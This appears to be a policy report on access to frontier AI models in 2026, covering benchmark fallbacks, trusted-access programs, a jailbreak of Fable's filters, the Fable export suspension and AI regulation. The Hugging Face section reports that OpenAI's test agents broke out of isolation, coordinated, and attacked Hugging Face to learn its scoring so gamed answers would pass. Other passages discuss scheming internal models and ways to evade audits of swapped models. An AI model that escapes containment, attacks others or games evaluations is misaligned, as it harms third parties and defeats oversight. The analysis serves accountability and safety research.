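Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, a higher rate than Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions. But a benchmark contains a higher share of science questions than ordinary use.

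Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used Opus as a fallback because the API refused so many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Counting refusals as failures instead made the biggest difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable fell from second place to 94th. The same change made almost no difference on the company's overall index (75.14% against 74.92%).

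Fable's lower GPQA score is mostly due to refusals, not a poor grasp of science. Opus's correct answers account for the difference of 37.6 percentage points between the two scores, so Fable must have refused at least that share of the questions. It answered at most 62.4% of them and got at least 89% of those right. The higher score is close to what someone using Anthropic's own app would experience, and the lower one applies to an API customer without a fallback. Neither measures what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the filters, which matters most for judging the danger.

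Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, was harder to score because Opus could take over halfway through. Claude Code, the program that ran the tests, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work. On the tasks Fable did alone, it came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 23.8%. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If Opus had taken over in all of those, the overall score would have been about 21%, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and takeovers differently.

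On ProgramBench, another coding test, Fable's classifiers block the tasks altogether, as Mowshowitz notes. Any score for "Fable" there would belong to Opus.

Anthropic's own tests show how much a filter can narrow the gap between models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, but its classifiers diverted 20.9% of the trials to Opus, and it scored 84.3%. The diversion removed about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus.

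ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, objected to the retention rule. Its test questions are useful only while they stay private, because a developer could train on leaked questions and raise its model's score without making the model more capable. ARC Prize therefore requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. To test Fable at launch, it would have had to trust Anthropic not to train on the retained questions. It offered to publish results if it could test Fable without handing over the questions. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, eventually reported a comparison of Fable with a later model on one of ARC Prize's tests.

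Testers have since begun to report the effect of fallbacks. For Fable 5.1 in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench score of 85.02% with fallbacks and 79.03% if tasks that used them count as failures. Artificial Analysis reports that fallback models produced about 4% of the text in its tests. Vals AI also ranked Fable 5.1 first, at 35.03%, on a test of how well models can develop language models by themselves. Under the original hidden safeguard, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether a score like that reflected the model's ability or the company's interference with it.

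### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

All these testers relied on Anthropic to report each switch. Other researchers try to detect a substitution without the provider's help.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a provider is running the open-weight model it claims to run. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and sends the same prompts to that copy and to the provider. In a simple version, the auditor collects one answer per prompt from the provider and 99 from the authentic copy, gives each answer a numerical score, and notes where the provider's answer ranks among the 100. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, the provider is probably running something else.

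The researchers tried the test on different models and on quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. A quantized copy is harder to detect because it behaves much like the original. The test needs to resemble ordinary traffic, since a dishonest provider that recognized an audit could serve the real model until the audit was over.

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used an earlier test of this kind on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those from the published weights. A mismatch does not prove fraud, because the provider may have quantized the model openly or set it up incorrectly.

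A provider can make cheating much harder to detect by mixing substitute answers with real ones. If it swaps only one answer in ten, the average difference the auditor is looking for shrinks to a tenth. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many. An audit that needs 200 answers to catch a complete swap would need about 20,000 to catch the one-in-ten swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that tests based on text alone work poorly against such subtle substitutions. Auditors do better when they can see the probabilities the model assigned to each word, but a provider can withhold these.

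Closed models are harder to check, because outsiders have no authentic copy to compare with what they are served. They can save a model's answers and repeat the same questions later, as Mercor did. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model, rewrote the system prompt or adjusted a classifier.

A safeguard aimed at a few subjects is also easy to miss. At a trigger rate of 0.03%, an auditor sending typical requests would need about 2,300 for an even chance of setting off Anthropic's hidden safeguard once, and would then have to notice that the answer was slightly worse. An auditor who already suspected which subject it targeted could find it much faster. In June 2026, researchers knew where to look only because Anthropic had told them.

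Special hardware could give better evidence. Some processors can produce a signed certificate of the program they are running, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses using these processors to prove which model produced an answer. For a closed model, a certificate could confirm that the weights and filters were the same as last week's without revealing either. An inspector with access to the company's records would still have to check that the certified system was the one the company had tested.

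## Who is given access to the strongest models

Providers also openly serve different versions of a model to different people. Anyone can pay for Claude Fable 5, whose filters send much security work to a weaker model. Approved defenders can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters. Companies use the term "trusted access" for giving vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Through vetting, the provider learns who the user is and who authorized the work, which a filter cannot determine.

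### From application to removal

If Claude's filters keep blocking the work of a small firm that tests its clients' defences, the firm can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. An administrator submits the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and describes the firm's work.

The lowest tier covers defensive work. A firm that also wants to develop attacks needs the middle tier, which requires more evidence. If the firm has no recognized accreditation, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. It also has to attest that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, so the vetting depends partly on the applicant's word.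 Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, compared with two days for the lowest tier.

Anthropic retains members' data to look for misuse, unless it has exempted them. The firm may use its new access only for internal security work until Anthropic separately approves its service to clients. Even then, those clients may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage at every tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

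OpenAI runs a similar program, Daybreak, which began in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's current tiers, using their published terms.

| Tier | Open to | Permitted work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration |
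| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks that test a system's defences | Proof of expertise, and stricter security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Mostly defensive work | Identity, plus a physical security key for individuals |
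| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorized attacks and advanced vulnerability research | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Daybreak's Red tier unlocks far more cybersecurity help than its Blue tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test of how often the company's models completed advanced cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

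Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Blue may help much more with routine defence, which this test did not measure. But people whose job is to attack systems with permission need a model with different training. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the previous version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as mainly more permissive than the public model. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain tasks, such as finding unknown flaws, so approved users now get some abilities the public model lacks as well as fewer refusals.

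### Separate vetting for biology

Anthropic's cyber program leaves its biology filters in place. The biology program that Anthropic planned in June would lift Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cyber ones. Separating the programs limits the damage from a vetting mistake, since a criminal who poses as a network tester does not also get help with biological viruses.

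OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology program. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a research purpose that fits its mission. The applicant must also vouch for its controls on insiders, including a named person who oversees access, and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in the life sciences, to vetted organisations. Requiring researchers to belong to an institution is sensible because the institution can supervise them more closely than OpenAI can, but the rule excludes capable scientists who work alone. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

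### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The restriction had some outside support, including *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary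 to me* (Willison, 2026).

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

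In August, Anthropic began letting Enterprise customers scan their software with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model.

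This is a good compromise for defenders who need to fix flaws but don't need exploits. It does not remove the risk, because attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it for scanning.

In October, Anthropic opened applications for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and said that Glasswing members would move into its top tier.

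### How far the head start reaches

Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. The purpose of Glasswing was to let defenders find and fix flaws before then.

A few well-chosen members can protect many people. Once OpenBSD's developers had fixed the 27-year-old flaw, anyone who installed the update was safe from it, whether or not they had access to Mythos. This doesn't work for software that a hospital has written for itself, because nobody outside the hospital will check it.

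Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June were one in a thousand. By the time the others could apply for Mythos in October, Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, which was similarly good at building exploits. Defenders outside Glasswing could use Claude Security from August if they were on the right plan, and otherwise had to rely on weaker models or on other people's fixes. Defenders therefore had a real head start in securing widely shared software, but little or none for much other software.

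Defenders also do not always need access to the strongest model. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which warned that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Claude Security helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks while running on the public model Opus 4.8, before it moved to Mythos. For an organisation with a backlog of known flaws, a good repair tool built on a weaker model may be more useful than a better way to find new flaws.

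OpenAI chose broader access from the start. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added tiers to its own program and offered more powerful models to users who passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's narrower rollout. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal or fake.

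Outsiders had already used Mythos Preview without permission. If each member has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, growing from 40 members to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak that month from about a third to 87%. Those running a large program therefore have to assume that vetting will sometimes fail, and limit what an intruder can do. Anthropic requires members that use API keys to replace them at least every seven days. In the ShinyHunters case, thieves used a stolen key for three weeks. Under Anthropic's rule, they would have had at most one week unless they stole another key.

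### Picking winners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company left out may have weaker defences than its competitors, and a security company may also lose customers.

CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, three large security companies, were among Glasswing's first partners. OpenAI also lets them build its Daybreak models into products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Admitting them early was defensible because their products protect many organisations, but it also gave them an advantage over smaller competitors, even if neither AI company intended that.

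The entry requirements favour established organisations too. A new firm cannot meet Anthropic's one-year rule, so without an accreditation or similar proof it has to wait for the middle tier. Independent researchers cannot apply for that tier at all, although people who work alone find many software flaws. Looser rules would help them but also make it easier for a criminal to register a company and apply.

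One remedy is to have someone other than the provider set the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter conditions as a model becomes more capable. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would define the tiers and the evidence each requires. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it similarly suggested that an independent third party might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body would have no products to promote, which would answer the complaint about favouritism. But it might be slower, and a delay of a few months could use up most of the head start.

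### Europe and other outsiders

Mythos Preview's first partners were mostly American. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO gained access in the June expansion, about eight weeks later, according to a Financial Times report cited by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI initially offered GPT-Rosalind only to businesses in the United States. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, almost five months after the launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

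On the same day, duties to report software vulnerabilities took effect under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. TNW (2026) had noted that the deadline was pressing for Europeans who maintain open-source software. These maintainers took on new legal duties while American companies were deciding who could use the best tools for finding flaws. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security could help some of them, but Anthropic also chooses who receives the money.

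Wider eligibility has not given European organisations equal access terms. A European operator that wants Anthropic's top tier, for example to test a power grid, has to accept a review that involves the US government. Access for ENISA does not solve this, because the agency can share warnings and advice but cannot test every operator's systems.

Organisations without access can lobby for it, wait, or use an open-weight model without needing anyone's approval. Hugging Face used an open-weight model after its break-in in July 2026. OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access program only afterwards. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere".

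### The provider as the most privileged user

Even Glasswing's members have less access than the staff of the company that built the model. Employees can use a model months before customers do, sometimes without its safeguards, and can use models the company never releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) called this internal deployment and argued that almost nobody was governing it.

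They expected companies to have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do AI research helps its developer build a better one, and selling access would let competitors share the benefit. METR's later estimate that AI had greatly sped up progress at Anthropic makes this incentive look stronger than it did in 2025.

Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. In the first, a company gives its research to a model without realizing that the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could then gain access to computers and influence the design of its successors while appearing to do ordinary work. In the second, the company gets so far ahead that it gains economic and political power without the public or the government noticing.

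Both were forecasts, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their internal models. They recommend applying trusted access inside the company by giving employees different levels of access according to need. They also recommend that companies test models for scheming before internal use, set up two internal oversight bodies, tell selected government agencies what the models can do, and prepare joint emergency plans.

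By November 2026, Axios reported, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult to control in tests. Some believed the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether future models should stay inside the companies for good. Anthropic, which had already paused its general releases of new frontier models, replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

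### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's reply. Hugging Face could not at first identify the attackers, which turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. The company had reduced their refusals and removed its usual filters to test their full ability. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with no direct access to the internet, but the agents broke out of it. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

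| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
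| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI at first said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They concluded instead that the agents already knew how to produce the answers without solving the problems properly, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

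No rule about who may use a model would have prevented this. The users were OpenAI's own researchers, who had permission and a good reason to run the test, and nobody asked the agents to attack another company. Only better training, containment and monitoring can address a model that pursues an ordinary goal by means its users never approved, because identity checks and terms of use protect against people with bad intentions.

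The incident does not show how often this happens in everyday internal use, because OpenAI had deliberately made the models more willing to attack and had given them very difficult problems and a lot of time. OpenAI found that the models behaved worst when a task might be impossible. The week it took to notice the incident is harder to excuse, and the company admits that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since deactivated the prototype and tightened its monitoring.

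Trusted access carries the same danger. About three weeks after admitting responsibility, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted defenders without its cyber filters. It acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In September it limited the most advanced cyber features of its next model, Astra, to a small group of testers, and said it had also worked to stop the model from taking unauthorized actions on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run their agents in isolated environments and monitor them, but its own isolated environment failed in July, and a small security firm is unlikely to build a better one.

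## What governments can require of a company that hosts its model

Providers decide who may use their models, but a government can overrule them. Closed deployment makes this easy because officials who want a hosted model changed or withdrawn have only one company to instruct.

An order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, often in countries where the order has no force. Officials could regulate the companies that host open models for customers, but that would not stop an attacker who runs the model on their own machine.

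A government's mistakes in using its power over a hosted model also do more harm, because customers have no copy of their own to fall back on. The US government first used this power against a released model in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's filters. Anthropic reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

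On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Both were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

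The shutdown also affected businesses that used Fable inside other products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that coding tools and sales platforms can call a model through an API, and that some switch to the newest model automatically. It advised companies to search for such connections and find out which of their foreign staff could use the models through them.

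On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic already knew who these users were, so it could sort them by nationality much more easily than it could sort the public. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos access for its other partners, including those abroad.

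In the meantime, Anthropic had trained the extra classifier whose effects Mercor measured. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks ordinary programming more often.

### Disagreement over the evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

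Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not detail the security concern. It later gave the same tasks to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Eight models reproduced the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

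If these results are right, the behaviour in the report added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere throughout the shutdown. The results do not rule out that someone could have developed the technique into something worse. The government may have feared this, but it has published no evidence for it.

Anthropic was testing its own product, so outside opinion matters. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

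Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

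This is in tension with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12. But if Anthropic's account is fair, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

The order also looked political. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government acted by private letter and without a published standard.

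### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the Anthropic letter the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

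Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and parts of its legal basis turned out to be weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

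The larger problem is whether a person who sends Claude a question and reads the answer has received an export. Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, and BIS has generally understood "release" to mean revealing the technology itself, such as its source code. It has also generally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

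Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a hosted model one.

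Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which an answer that helps someone develop a controlled cyber weapon is itself controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could justify shutting off the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

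The law therefore fits closed deployment poorly, because it applies most naturally to weights, which a provider that hosts its model never sends to customers. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of those needed to repair the safeguards. Publishing the weights might not subject a model to controls either, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

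The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so the legal question may remain unresolved until the government sends another such letter.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where inspectors can check serial numbers. This is half right for hosted models, because Anthropic's control of its servers made it easy to stop the service but did very little to help separate foreigners from Americans.

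### Government approval for GPT-5.6 Sol's customers

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. The government had requested the limit because of possible cybersecurity risks. About 20 customers qualified at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

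OpenAI agreed to the restriction before launch, so no customer lost a service they were using. But the episode was in one way more troubling than the Fable order, because the government issued no formal order that a customer could challenge in court and was choosing OpenAI's customers without publishing its criteria. OpenAI could technically have refused, but Anthropic had just lost two models overnight. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of approval to become the long-term norm and expected a wider release within weeks.

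### The American review

Federal law does not require AI companies to submit their models for review. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary system. It instructed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

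Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. A full review therefore delays defenders too. If an equally capable open-weight model would arrive four months after the closed one was ready, the review would use up about a quarter of the defenders' head start. The tests also don't cover biology, where misuse could do more harm.

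The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos under a different law. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. Participation is therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense, since a company that declines risks restrictions on its model.

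Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do may be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. When the Fable controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, along with computing power, staff, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

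The White House did not publish the framework. It also did not publish the measures the framework uses, as Wang reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

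Keeping the review framework secret favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big developers have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed them. Those left out cannot check how far the reported exemption for American open-weight models goes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that research centres already funded by the government act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would do little to weaken security. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the rules for choosing partners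 and explain how to appeal a decision.

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union and two American states have passed laws that bind AI developers. The table sets them beside the executive order.

| Rule | Main requirement | Treatment of open-weight models | How officials check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | None; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | No distinction in the order, but a reported exemption for American models | Classified tests |
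| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk | The European Commission can demand documents and access, and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Same duties | Incident reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits by the attorney general |
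| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Same duties | Incident reports, a new state office and lawsuits by the attorney general |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, but open models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also test them against attacks, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

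A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to write a safety framework and to report to the EU's AI Office how they have assessed and reduced the risks. They also promise to protect the weights from theft, unless people can already download a more capable model. This exception is a sensible use of marginal risk, since theft does little extra damage when a better model is already available.

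### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission, through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets its AI Office evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the office to request the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that employees have.

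The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot learn the tests. The Commission appoints the experts after considering any shared staff or ownership and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object that an expert is not independent, but it does not choose the expert, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their embedded evaluators. But the experts must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn no more from them than it did from METR's redacted report.

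*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request, after an evaluation, that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. This power applies to both open and closed models, but the developer of an open model can only stop distributing it.

The July regulation adds an emergency power for the Commission to keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. Such a shutdown need not spread worldwide as Fable's did, because providers can block a region far more easily than a nationality.

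So far the Commission has mostly used its new powers to request information. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* describes the first reported use, a round of requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that there were more than 30. The Commission has not yet shown how quickly it could carry out a full inspection.

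Europe also regulates what AI systems produce. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until at least December 2027, but banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent from December 2, 2026. A company that hosts its model can comply by filtering requests, which the developers of open image models cannot do.

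### The two state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new model, these developers must also publish a report that includes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

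SB 53 also applies to models that a company keeps to itself. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and must explain how they protect unreleased weights. Officials therefore get some information about these models, but it comes from the developers themselves.

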